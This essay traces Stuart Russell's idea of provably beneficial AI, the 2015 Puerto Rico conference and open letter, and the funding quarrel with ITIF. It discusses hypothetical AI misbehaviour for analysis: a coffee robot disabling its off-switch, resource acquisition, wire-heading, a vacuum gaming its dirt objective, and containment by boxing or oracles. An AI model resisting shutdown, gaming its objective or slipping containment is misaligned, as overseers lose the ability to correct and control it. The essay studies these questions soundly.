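# Provably Beneficial AI and the Fear That Talk of Safety Would Cost AI Research Its Support

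## What the term means and what was in dispute

Provably beneficial AI is the research aim of designing AI systems that can be mathematically proven, under stated assumptions, to leave people better off than they would be without them. The name comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook and began promoting the idea in 2015. In 2025 the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gave Russell a $25,000 award for his work on the theory and for his part in creating the field of AI safety (AAAI, 2025).

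Russell presented the idea with a warning that AI built in the usual way would grow more dangerous as it grew more capable. Many colleagues did not welcome it. Some thought the danger imaginary, and others worried that such talk would frighten the public and legislators, who might then stop funding AI research. Russell and his allies replied that people would enjoy the benefits of AI only if someone dealt with the risks.

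### The standard model and the coffee robot

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner receives a goal and a cost function and finds the lowest-cost path. A reinforcement learning system receives a rule for scoring outcomes and learns, by trial and error, whatever behaviour earns the highest total score. Control theory, statistics and economics also minimise a cost or maximise a utility that comes from outside the calculation.

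The model applies a definition of human intelligence to machines. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) writes that humans are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. He thinks the mistake was to apply this test to machines, because people have every right to pursue their own objectives but a machine ought to pursue ours, which we seldom manage to write down completely. Value misalignment is the gap between the machine's objective and what people want.

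Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch a cup of coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, the probability of coffee drops to zero. A machine that ranks its options by that probability alone will therefore prefer a disabled off-switch to a working one, as long as someone might press the switch and disabling it takes little effort. This preference follows from the objective, even if nobody gave the robot a wish to live. Russell put it this way in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from January 2017: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning favours acquiring money or computing power, which improve the odds of achieving almost any goal.

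The argument applies only to a machine that can represent its own off-switch and interfere with it, so it is mainly about future systems. Prominent researchers still rejected it. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers built one in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals and still fail to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answered both in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He wrote that a machine needs no instinct to preserve itself, because self-preservation is a subgoal of nearly every objective. He also replied that Brooks's program might understand the trouble it was causing, but would act no differently if its objective left that trouble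 out.

Russell's favourite present-day case is the software that picks what people see on social media. Its objective is to maximise clicks, which it can do by showing people what they like or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. *Human Compatible* blamed the second method for a resurgence of fascism, among other things. The later paper said only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism, which is about as strong a claim as the example supports.

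### Turing and Wiener

These worries are nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing raised them in two radio talks. In *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May, Turing (1951) imagined people keeping thinking machines "in a subservient position" by cutting the power at strategic moments, but said that our species should still feel "greatly humbled". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he went further, predicting that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

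Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to Russell's diagnosis in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also warned that if the rules for winning a war game did not match what the country wanted, a machine that learned strategy from such games might win "on points" at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that when we cannot intervene to correct such a machine, we had better make certain its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

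Russell quotes Wiener's sentence in his slides but omits a clause from the middle. The clause says that people would be unable to step in because the machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for them to have the information in time. Wiener's concern is that people are too slow. Russell adds that the machine has a reason to prevent the interruption, a stronger claim that he needs the coffee argument to support.

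### "Beneficial" and "provably"

In lecture slides from UC Berkeley, an intelligent machine is one that achieves its own objectives, while a beneficial machine achieves ours. "Beneficial" in Russell's phrase sets the standard as what people themselves prefer, with no outside list of correct values. Russell lists several hard questions that this leaves open: how a machine should act when its choices affect people who want different things, how much weight the preferences of malicious people deserve, and how to keep a machine from altering people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

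"Provably" names the kind of evidence. The 2017 slides lay out a recipe. Write down a formal problem for the machine to solve, assume that it solves the problem arbitrarily well, and then prove that the person is better off with the machine. If *U* stands for how well things go by the person's real preferences, the theorem has roughly this form:

E[*U* with the machine] ≥ E[*U* without it]

where E is the expected value, an average over everything that is uncertain. The sign is "greater than or equal to", so a machine that makes no difference at all passes the test. And since the statement concerns an average, a proof of it is compatible with a bad outcome on a particular day.

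A theorem of this sort is true of a model, and it applies to a real machine only as far as the model's assumptions hold. The machine must really be solving the stated problem, and its starting beliefs must not exclude the truth. If it gives zero probability to the preferences a person in fact has, no amount of evidence can raise that probability, because updating multiplies it, and zero times anything is zero. The person's behaviour must also reveal something about what he or she wants. This is a substantial assumption, since Russell himself describes human beings in his slides as "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed". Finally, the model must leave out nothing important about the world.

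Public descriptions tend to omit these conditions. AAAI's award notice describes Russell's key result as showing that machines solving "assistance games" are provably beneficial to humans. In these formal problems, a machine serves a person whose preferences it does not know at the start. Russell himself makes the narrower claim that such a machine has "non-negative value" to people, under certain assumptions about its initial beliefs. The slides still list the general result as a "desired theorem", and the last step of the recipe is to move the theory "gradually towards reality".

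### Why AI researchers feared for their funding

The term "AI winter" dates from a panel at AAAI's 1984 annual meeting, where two veterans of the funding cuts of the 1970s warned that enthusiasm for AI was again excessive. They described a chain reaction, by analogy with nuclear winter, in which pessimism among AI researchers spreads to the press, funders cut their budgets, and serious research ends. Because this account begins with researchers' own pessimism, it may help to explain why a later generation was so sensitive about colleagues who spoke of catastrophe.

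The best-documented AI winter is the British one. By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, a public funding body, worried that AI was not delivering the promised results, while the main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were asking for money to buy expensive American computers. According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council therefore turned to an outsider, the mathematician Sir James Lighthill. He spent two months reading and talking to people in the field.

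The council published his survey, with comments by other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill wrote that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised", and that machine translation had cost enormous sums for very little useful result. He identified one general cause, the combinatorial explosion: the number of ways to combine facts grows so quickly with the number of facts that methods which work on a toy problem fail on a real one. He judged industrial automation and computer models of the brain more favourably, and was most critical of the work on robots that was supposed to join the two.

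In a passage that bears directly on the later dispute, Lighthill reports that respected scientists had written to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He took the letters as one more inflated forecast, not as a cause for alarm, and suggested comparing the field's past predictions with its performance.

Funding for basic AI research in Britain then quickly disappeared, according to Bushell, and an overview published with the report's text says that the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. Lighthill's part in this is less certain. The historian Jon Agar, in *What is science for?*, shows that the research council gave early guidance for the supposedly independent report, so the funders may already have partly made up their minds. AI researchers were not united against the report either, since Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of Edinburgh's leading figures,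 sided with Lighthill.

The second collapse came at the end of the 1980s. Companies had invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but these proved inadequate for many of the jobs their buyers had in mind. Lisp Machines, which made computers designed for AI work, went bankrupt in 1987. Russell remembers having 25 students in his Berkeley AI course in 1990; by 2019 he had more than 900.

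Unmet promises caused both AI winters, and fear of the technology played no visible part in either. The winters show that support for AI can vanish quickly, which makes the anxiety understandable, but they are poor evidence that warnings make it vanish. If anything, they suggest a different risk, because a warning about superhuman machines is also a forecast that such machines are possible, and forecasts of that kind helped embarrass the field in 1973.

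### Friendly AI and the AAAI panel

Before Russell introduced his phrase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI risk from outside academia, had coined the term "Friendly AI" for highly intelligent systems that reliably act on human values. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that designers should build friendliness in from the start. He acknowledged that their designs might be flawed and that the machine would keep changing as it learned. Russell and Peter Norvig described the idea in their textbook, but it remained marginal in academic AI.

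The profession's own study was more reassuring. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, convened a panel on long-term AI futures, with Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chair. AAAI asked it to examine the "myths and potential realities" behind anxieties about AI among the public and scientists. One group studied the long-term fears, another studied nearer problems such as privacy and criminal use, and a third studied law and ethics. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" (machines designing ever more intelligent machines) and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel still wanted more research on verifying what complex systems will do. The group on long-term fears also suggested outreach to tell people how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt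 comfortable.

That advice looks like the later call to talk less about danger, but the panelists recommended reassurance because they thought the fears were mistaken. The interim report does not mention a threat to research budgets. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later talk, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. He added that within five years many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally learning to see and hear.

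The panel led to a standing project, which Horvitz (2014) introduced in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. One of the project's reports stated that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Russell suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against anything that sounded like an attack. This was a guess about motives, and the panel's record suggests that at least some of the sceptics simply believed what they said.

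### Three claims that the debate runs together

Much of the quarrel that followed was hard to settle because people argued about three claims as if they were one.

The funding argument is the factual claim that safety framing, which presents AI work mainly as preventing harm, lowers public, political and financial support for the research. Surveys and budgets can provide evidence for or against this claim, as long as it is clear whose support is meant and for what. For example, a voter who is afraid of AI might want less money for new capabilities and more for safety research.

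The claim that warnings reduce funding usually comes with the advice that researchers should say less about risk. The advice follows only if losing the support would do more harm than the warnings do good. Nobody can judge that without a view on how large the risks are, which the two sides already disagreed about. Someone could also accept that warnings reduce funding and still think that scientists owe them to the public. Russell's 2017 slides list "Don't mention risks, it might be bad for funding" among bad reasons for ignoring the problem, and give four examples in response: nuclear power, genetically modified organisms, tobacco and global warming. The slide does not state the lesson, but presumably it is that silence about harm ends badly. If so, the examples address the advice and leave open whether warnings reduce funding.

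The mitigation argument concerns the technology itself. Russell argued that "if the risks are not successfully mitigated, there will be no benefits". He was answering people such as Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had said that to argue against AI was to argue against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Taken literally, Russell's claim holds only for a catastrophe that ends everything. In his own comparison, nuclear power, he says accidents "greatly reduced" the benefits without eliminating them. The weaker claim, that unmanaged risks will prevent a large share of the benefits, is easier to defend and still supports most of his argument. In Scientific American, Russell wrote of solving the safety problem "well enough to move forward in AI", which makes safety work a condition of progress in AI.

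Even then, the mitigation argument supports speaking openly only if open discussion helps reduce the risks. Russell thought it did. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that the safety culture of advanced societies would deal with AI's risks without anyone sounding an alarm, and Russell answered that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail. If he was right and the funding argument is also correct, AI researchers face a trade-off, because the warnings that protect the benefits of AI would also reduce funding for the research.

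## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 and the first uses of the term

Russell rejected that trade-off. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), interview notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, records his view that colleagues sometimes took claims about risk as an attack on the field by people afraid of technology. He thought they had misjudged what was at stake. He was already making the mitigation argument, and added that society would tolerate AI, like nuclear power, only if people saw it as safe.

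If support collapses when a technology looks dangerous, then the fear of losing funding is a reason to make AI safe, because doing so protects the field. This reasoning has a gap, though, since people can also think a technology is safe because nobody has warned them about it.

Russell told GiveWell that the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two, and expected them to need a few years to publish a framework and get useful results. He thought the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was likely to fund a full programme only after that. But a much larger group met within a year, and days later a private donor offered $10 million.

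### Who met, and under what rules

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded in 2014, hosted the conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the conference's aim as finding research that would "help maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls". The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company, along with Russell, his co-author Norvig, and Horvitz and Selman, who had led the AAAI panel of 2008.

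The conference drew an unusual mixture of guests, including Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI; Google's general counsel; Yudkowsky; and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had revived public interest in the danger. The participant biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also list economists, a hedge fund partner and a former White House technology official who had moved to Google.

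No journalists attended, and FLI promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission, so as to allow "candid and constructive discussions". According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the organisers had planned the meeting for at least six months without telling the press, and afterwards would not provide a complete list of the roughly 70 attendees. By October FLI had published names under a group photograph. The secrecy makes sense if researchers feared they might look disloyal to the field if they admitted to being worried, or careless if they were not.

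Most of the programme covered subjects that would not offend AI researchers, such as jobs, liability law and the prospects for human-level AI. Only one session, on Sunday afternoon, was about the intelligence explosion. It was titled "science or fiction?", and its speakers included Selman, Bostrom and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds*, McMillan (2015) found it remarkable that Musk attended an event of this kind.

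### "Provably aligned" and "provably beneficial"

Russell gave his talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, on the morning of Saturday, 3 January. A slide about two thirds of the way through the deck is headed "Proposal" and has three lines: "Not just AI", "Provably* beneficial* AI" and "Yes, but how?"

Russell's talk at the Puerto Rico conference appears to be the first use of the exact phrase. The date comes from the conference programme, which lists the talk, because the file is undated and Russell gave a public lecture with the same title in Cambridge later that year (Krakovna 2015, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*). He may well have used the phrase with an earlier audience.

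Russell had certainly used a phrase similar to "provably beneficial" before the conference. In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published *The Myth Of AI* on Edge, a website where scientists debate one another. Lanier (2014) attacked the "mythology" around AI, blamed overpromising for the AI winters, and called the current fears a silly way to express anxiety about technology. Russell replied that the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a summary from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Russell advised, is dated 8 December and confirms that this wording came before the conference. He used it again in a 2015 essay for Edge. Neither phrase appears in GiveWell's notes from February 2014.

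In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interviewer asked Russell what "provably aligned" meant. He called it "a deliberately provocative statement", because "provably" and "human values" seem incompatible. That may explain the asterisks on the January slide, one on each word, which have no footnotes.

The two phrases mean different things. An aligned machine is one without value misalignment, but it could still be incompetent. "Beneficial" describes results, so a proof of benefit also needs assumptions about how well the machine pursues its objective and about the world it acts in. In the interview, Russell described another kind of guarantee. He said the machine might not understand some bits of human values "in the corners", but if it had the basics right, it should be possible to show that it "cannot be very harmful".

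His own slides give a reason to doubt this. If an objective leaves out some element of human values, they warn, the best policy for that objective often pushes the missing element to an extreme. Suppose a machine divides ten units of a resource between *x*, which its objective counts, and *y*, which people also care about but forgot to mention:

maximise *x*, subject to *x* + *y* = 10 and *y* ≥ 0

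The answer is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0. The machine is right that people want *x*, but it has still wiped out something else they value. A less capable machine might stop at *x* = 6 and do less damage. Russell wrote in the Edge essay that nobody yet understood how much more harm small errors in alignment do as decision-making improves. He told Quanta Magazine that he did not know whether smarter machines would need more exact values, a question on which much of the case for "provably" depends.

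### The research routes on the slides

Russell answered "Yes, but how?" with a list of research problems. The first was boxing, which means sealing an AI system off from its surroundings. His slide included the qualification "But not completely!", since a system with no output is useless. Even limited output could be dangerous, however. Earlier in the talk, Russell had said that a dangerous AI would not need an army of robots. An internet connection would be more than enough, because people also influence the world with words.

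One could instead restrict the system to answering questions, as an "oracle". Russell asked whether an oracle could be superintelligent without an agent inside it to direct its computations. To answer a hard question, a program must choose which lines of reasoning to follow and when to abandon them. Whatever makes those choices well is already pursuing a goal, even if its only actions are computations.

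The next idea was to proceed in steps, asking a superintelligent verifier whether a proposed agent is safe before switching the agent on. Russell had also raised this with GiveWell, noting that experts disagreed about whether anyone could formally state the requirements for a safe design. On the slide he asked a different question, whether it is easier to verify an agent that makes decisions of a given quality than to make decisions of that quality oneself. If it is no easier, the verifier must be as capable as the agent it checks, and people would need some other reason to trust the verifier.

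Russell also wanted a formal theory of agents for determining whether a machine objectively has a certain goal or could ever violate a certain condition. His two examples of violations were a machine changing its own primary goals and a machine preventing people from changing them. A design that locks the machine's goals in place would rule out only the first.

He explained to Quanta Magazine how hard such proofs might be, using DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games. It would be fairly easy to prove that DQN as written can never change its goal of raising the score, because it can only make moves in the game. If it had a robot arm, it might reach into the console and alter whatever produces the score, which is known as wire-heading. The proof would then have to cover the console and the arm.

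Proof is harder still when a system can modify itself. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Russell said that if a system could rewrite itself into any program, one could not prove that all its possible successors have some desired property. A real system would base its changes on its present code and its experience, which might narrow the range enough for a proof, but he admitted that little was known about this. For proofs about the physical world, he pointed to work on air traffic control, where researchers assume only that aeroplanes accelerate within certain limits and prove that no collision can occur as long as they do.

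### Learning values from behaviour

Russell's most developed proposal was to have machines learn human values by watching people. The technique, inverse reinforcement learning, reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from behaviour and working out what score it seems to maximise. In the Edge essay, Russell gives the example of a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and infers that people sometimes want coffee. The robot learns what its owner wants so that it can help, without coming to want coffee itself.

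The slides promise theorems on "probably approximately aligned learning". The name adapts a standard idea in the theory of machine learning, and such a theorem would presumably look like this:

P(error in the learned values ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

In words, after enough observations the machine's estimate of a person's values is very likely to be close to the truth, where ε sets how close and δ is the chance of failure. This guarantee is much weaker than what most people take "provably" to mean. It also doesn't limit how much harm an error of size ε can do, which is the problem of *x* and *y* again. Russell listed as a separate task working out the potential loss to people as a function of both the error and the agent's intelligence.

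Russell also sketched a cooperative version, in which the machine and the person play one game. The machine looks for a reward function whose Nash equilibria (outcomes where no player gains by changing strategy alone) are the best for people. It begins with broad beliefs about what people might want and avoids risk, so it explores cautiously. In Edge, he imagined that such machines would have "an extended conversation with us" and read widely in our literature and history before doing anything serious. The assistance game developed from this sketch.

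His grounds for optimism were mostly practical. Books, films and the web contain huge amounts of evidence about how people act and how others judge them. Companies also need to solve at least part of the problem early. He told Quanta Magazine that a household robot that cooks the cat because the fridge is empty would destroy customers' confidence in such robots. This is a commercial form of the mitigation argument, and it works best for failures that customers can see.

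### Containment and the charge of Luddism

Near the end of the talk, Russell addressed four objections, the last of which was "You're just Luddites!!" He answered that the goal was "not to stop AI research" but "to allow it to continue by ensuring that outcomes are beneficial". He wanted AI researchers to treat the problem as part of their ordinary work, the way fusion researchers treat containment.

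Russell was arguing that the field should regard an unaligned system as one that does not yet work. His comparison with fusion is well chosen, but it may make his case look stronger than it is. A fusion reactor has to confine its fuel at very high temperatures, and if confinement fails, the reaction stops. Nobody could sell a reactor without containment, because it would produce no power. But an AI system with a slightly wrong objective can work very well for its owner, as software that maximises clicks does. Fusion researchers therefore have a motive to work on containment that AI developers may lack, at least until something goes badly wrong.

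Another of his answers may have unsettled the people he hoped to calm. He answered the objection that nobody can control research by citing the Asilomar meeting of 1975, where biologists accepted limits on their own DNA experiments. He had written in his comment for Edge that regulating basic AI research would be misguided, and on the slides he allowed for a global regulatory framework only "if it's needed". He could consistently say that a field was able to restrict itself but did not need to, yet a researcher anxious about funding would have noticed the claim that it could.

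Russell returned to the fusion argument in a later set of slides, asking whether fusion researchers are Luddites if they point out the need for containment. When a Washington think tank publicly accused AI researchers of being Luddites, the Future of Life Institute's *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites* replied that the movement wanted to ensure the continuation of AI research "by guaranteeing that AI remains beneficial".

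### The wording of the open letter

The conference produced an open letter, which Russell drafted and was the first to sign. Tegmark circulated it to find common ground between people who saw superintelligence as a threat to human survival and people such as Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who felt that one-sided press coverage was casting doubt on the field.

The letter on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) page first describes steady progress in AI and its "huge" potential benefits. It mentions the dangers only after that, in half a sentence: "because of the great potential of AI", researchers should study how to reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The case for safety research thus rests on how much good AI could do. Someone who thought catastrophe impossible could sign the letter, because "pitfalls"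 covers anything from lawsuits over self-driving cars to human extinction.

In *Artificial intelligence* (2015), Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who had signed the letter, addressed the obvious complaint that there is no need to call for beneficial AI because nobody wants AI to be harmful. He answered that the field usually judged a system by how well it performed a task, such as translating or driving, and seldom by its effect on the world. He thought the letter made sense even for people who did not worry about superintelligence.

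In a longer paper with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark list the research that the signatories had in mind. They call for AI that is "robust in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed", whereas engineers normally call a system robust if it keeps working when conditions change. Under the paper's definition, "robust and beneficial" means nearly the same as "provably beneficial", without using the provocative word "provably".

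The technical pages of the paper are far more modest. A verification theorem, its authors explain, has the form

if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ

and a system that passes can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or because ψ may be the wrong requirement. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with orders to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. They state outright that nobody can verify the requirement itself, since "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to check it against. On their own account, then, "guaranteed" was an aspiration.

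The paper orders its topics as carefully as the letter does, with economics first, law second and the intelligence explosion just before the conclusion. Russell and his co-authors argue mildly for studying such remote possibilities, on the grounds that a non-negligible chance of a fire is enough to justify home insurance. They also quote a 1994 paper by Etzioni and Daniel Weld, who wrote that "society will reject autonomous agents" without credible means of making them safe. Etzioni, one of the people most annoyed by the alarm, had thus made the mitigation argument himself two decades earlier. At the end, Russell and his co-authors note that some people had called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest".

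All this worked as a way of gathering signatures. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 on 11 January, and CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon reported more than 1,000. AI Magazine, which AAAI publishes, reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed by press time. FLI's page now lists 11,251. These numbers show that very few people objected to the sentence about pitfalls, but not how many signatories shared Russell's particular worry.

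### The press reads the letter

The letter was carefully worded, but BBC News announced that experts had pledged "to rein in AI research", almost the reverse of what Russell had said in San Juan. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) complained that within a day the media had described the letter as "apocalyptic" and "warning of a robot uprising". He wrote that fear sells advertising and that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of a robot with a gun.

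Tegmark listed eight errors. The first was scaremongering, but most of the others were ways of dismissing the danger, such as "It's impossible" and "Machines can't control humans". He also reported that most AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level AI within our lifetimes above 50 per cent. He wanted people to take the risk seriously but stay calm about it, which is hard to convey in a headline.

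Popular Science criticized the coverage most harshly, accusing reporters of lying to their readers. It pointed out that CNET and the BBC had quoted nobody who worked on the letter, and that the press kept repeating remarks by Musk and Stephen Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher. It called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software that might break privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

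The magazine was right about the headlines, but its own reading needed correcting. It presented runaway AI as a question that FLI hoped, without much urgency, somebody would explore. After Musk announced his donation and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, the magazine had to add an update admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. Selman's account of the letter was presumably honest, and so was that of Russell, who told his audience in San Juan that AI researchers might be "running blindfolded towards the biggest event in human history". The letter was vague enough for the two men to sign it for different reasons, and for journalists to decide for themselves what it was about.

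### Musk's $10 million

Musk's money went into a three-year international grant programme that FLI administered. Krakovna reports in *AI risk* that about 300 applications had arrived by March 2015, requesting $100 million in total, ten times Musk's pledge. *AI risk* also reports that in July FLI made awards to 37 teams, roughly one applicant in eight: 32 for research projects, four for outreach and one for a research centre.

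The winning projects covered as broad a range as the letter. Russell received a grant for work on value alignment, and Dietterich received one for work on detecting anomalies. Another project was titled "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests", and Alex Aiken's was about verifying mathematical properties of AI systems.

This case is awkward for the funding argument, because talk of danger plainly brought money in. But it is limited evidence, since the money came from one rich man who was already worried and wanted to fund safety research. His gift does not show how legislators or the public would treat AI research in general. The 300 applications do suggest that many researchers were willing to put their names to work on keeping AI beneficial once somebody offered to pay for it, although it is hard to know how many would have applied whatever the $10 million was for.

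## The Luddite Award of 2015 and the fear of lost funding

On 30 June 2015, in the week FLI awarded its grants, Russell went to Washington to debate whether superintelligent computers threatened humanity. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that campaigns for policies to speed up innovation, hosted the debate. ITIF's founder and president, Robert Atkinson, believed that talk of catastrophe would make AI research lose its support. He argued this at the debate and repeated it over the following year through a mock award and a report on AI "myths".

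### The panel of 30 June 2015

The invitation, ITIF's *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, asked whether the sky was really falling. It gave the sceptics' view that the fears were "hyperbolic nonsense, ungrounded in reality and detrimental to technological progress". The sceptics were making two complaints, that the fears were groundless and that they did harm. Either could be true without the other, since even a well-founded fear may frighten away funding.

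Besides Russell and Atkinson, the speakers were Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded; Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) lists Russell and Veloso as recipients of FLI grants.

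Soares, Veloso and Arkin did not want less AI research. "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI,'" Soares said, according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*. He objected that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable, while very little time went into getting them to conform to human goals. Veloso doubted that anyone would soon build a machine combining language, planning and the other abilities of a person, and she pointed out that even a hair dryer carries some danger. Arkin thought AI researchers were "an arrogant crew" who needed outside help. He suggested that applicants for National Science Foundation grants should explain the social implications of their work, without having an ethics panel judge their answers.

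Atkinson was the most enthusiastic speaker. InsideSources quotes him as saying that the country should be doubling or tripling AI research and that apocalyptic talk pushed "in the exact opposite direction". He also supported money for safety and, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, agreed that work should already be under way to build precautions into future systems. Veloso wanted more research funding for the same purpose. The quarrel was over what researchers should say in public. Atkinson accused some panelists of Luddism and scolded them for earlier statements that "suggest to policymakers and suggest to the media that we could all die".

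Soares replied that even a 5 per cent risk of human extinction, if researchers believed in one, would be "a huge frickin' deal". With about seven billion people alive, a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies amounts to an expected loss of 350 million lives. But his argument depends on believing the risk is that high, and he gave the audience no reason to believe it. He partly agreed with Atkinson about the press, complaining that he could hardly appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator.

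The panellists' guesses about when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years. Given that range, it is not surprising that they disagreed about how strongly to voice concerns about safety.

### The nomination and the argument behind it

On 21 December ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, given for the year's worst obstruction of technological progress. The award is named after Ned Ludd, the supposed leader of the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. The list began with "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Stephen Hawking, followed by advocates of a ban on "killer robots". The other nominees included states that restricted number-plate readers and a paper industry that opposed electronic labels.

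Musk was an odd nominee. His company SpaceX launched a rocket and landed it safely the same day, as The Conversation's *If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in* (2015) observed. ITIF had also defended his business the year before. The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) reports that the previous award went to four American states for stopping Tesla, another of his companies, from selling cars directly to customers.

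Atkinson's case for the nomination is the funding argument in full. Put in order, it has four steps:

1. Famous people describe AI as a threat to human survival, and the message spreads easily because films and books have prepared the public for evil machines.
2. Legislators become wary of AI, since none of them wants a reputation as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race".
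3. Funding for AI research dries up, apart from money "for how to control, rather than enable AI".
4. Society loses the benefits that the research would have produced, or waits longer for them.

The second step concerns blame. Voters might remember very clearly who paid for the early research if AI goes badly, though few will if it goes well. A cautious politician could therefore avoid funding AI research even while thinking a disaster very unlikely.

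The third step contains two predictions, that total funding will fall and that the remaining money will go to controlling AI. Russell had no reason to object to the second if total funding didn't fall. He would also have disputed the distinction between controlling AI and enabling it, since he thought a machine that pursues the wrong objective is a badly built machine. Money spent on getting a household robot to do what its owner wants makes the robot both safer and more useful.

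Atkinson's advice also depends on full machine autonomy being far off. In the nomination report, quoted at greatest length in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (Price, 2015), he allows that whether such autonomy is possible is debatable but insists that it is "a long, long way off (more like a century than a decade)". If the danger is a century away, a warning today achieves little and does not justify even a small loss of funding. Anyone who thought ten or twenty years possible would weigh the warning against the lost funding quite differently, even if they accepted all four steps.

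He thought the campaign against autonomous weapons, like the warnings about AI in general, worked against innovations that would improve people's lives. Gizmodo Australia quotes his view that robots would spare soldiers' lives and, if they attacked only known combatants, might also reduce civilian deaths.

### Russell and Tegmark's reply

The Future of Life Institute published a reply by Russell and Tegmark on 24 December. They first objected to the label "Luddite". Thousands of AI researchers had endorsed that year's two open letters, on beneficial AI and on autonomous weapons, and Turing and Wiener had worried about superhuman machines long before. If such people were Luddites, Russell and Tegmark wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". They also repeated what Russell had told his audience in San Juan, that the purpose was to keep AI research going.

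Russell and Tegmark answered that the predicted damage had not happened. The debate about AI risk had heated up over the previous two years, and in that time the field had received more investment than ever. Musk, one of ITIF's alleged Luddites, had given $10 million for safety research, and the Leverhulme Foundation had followed with $15 million. Musk and others had also just founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, with a commitment of $1 billion, a large share of it from Musk. Russell and Tegmark called it "arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history".

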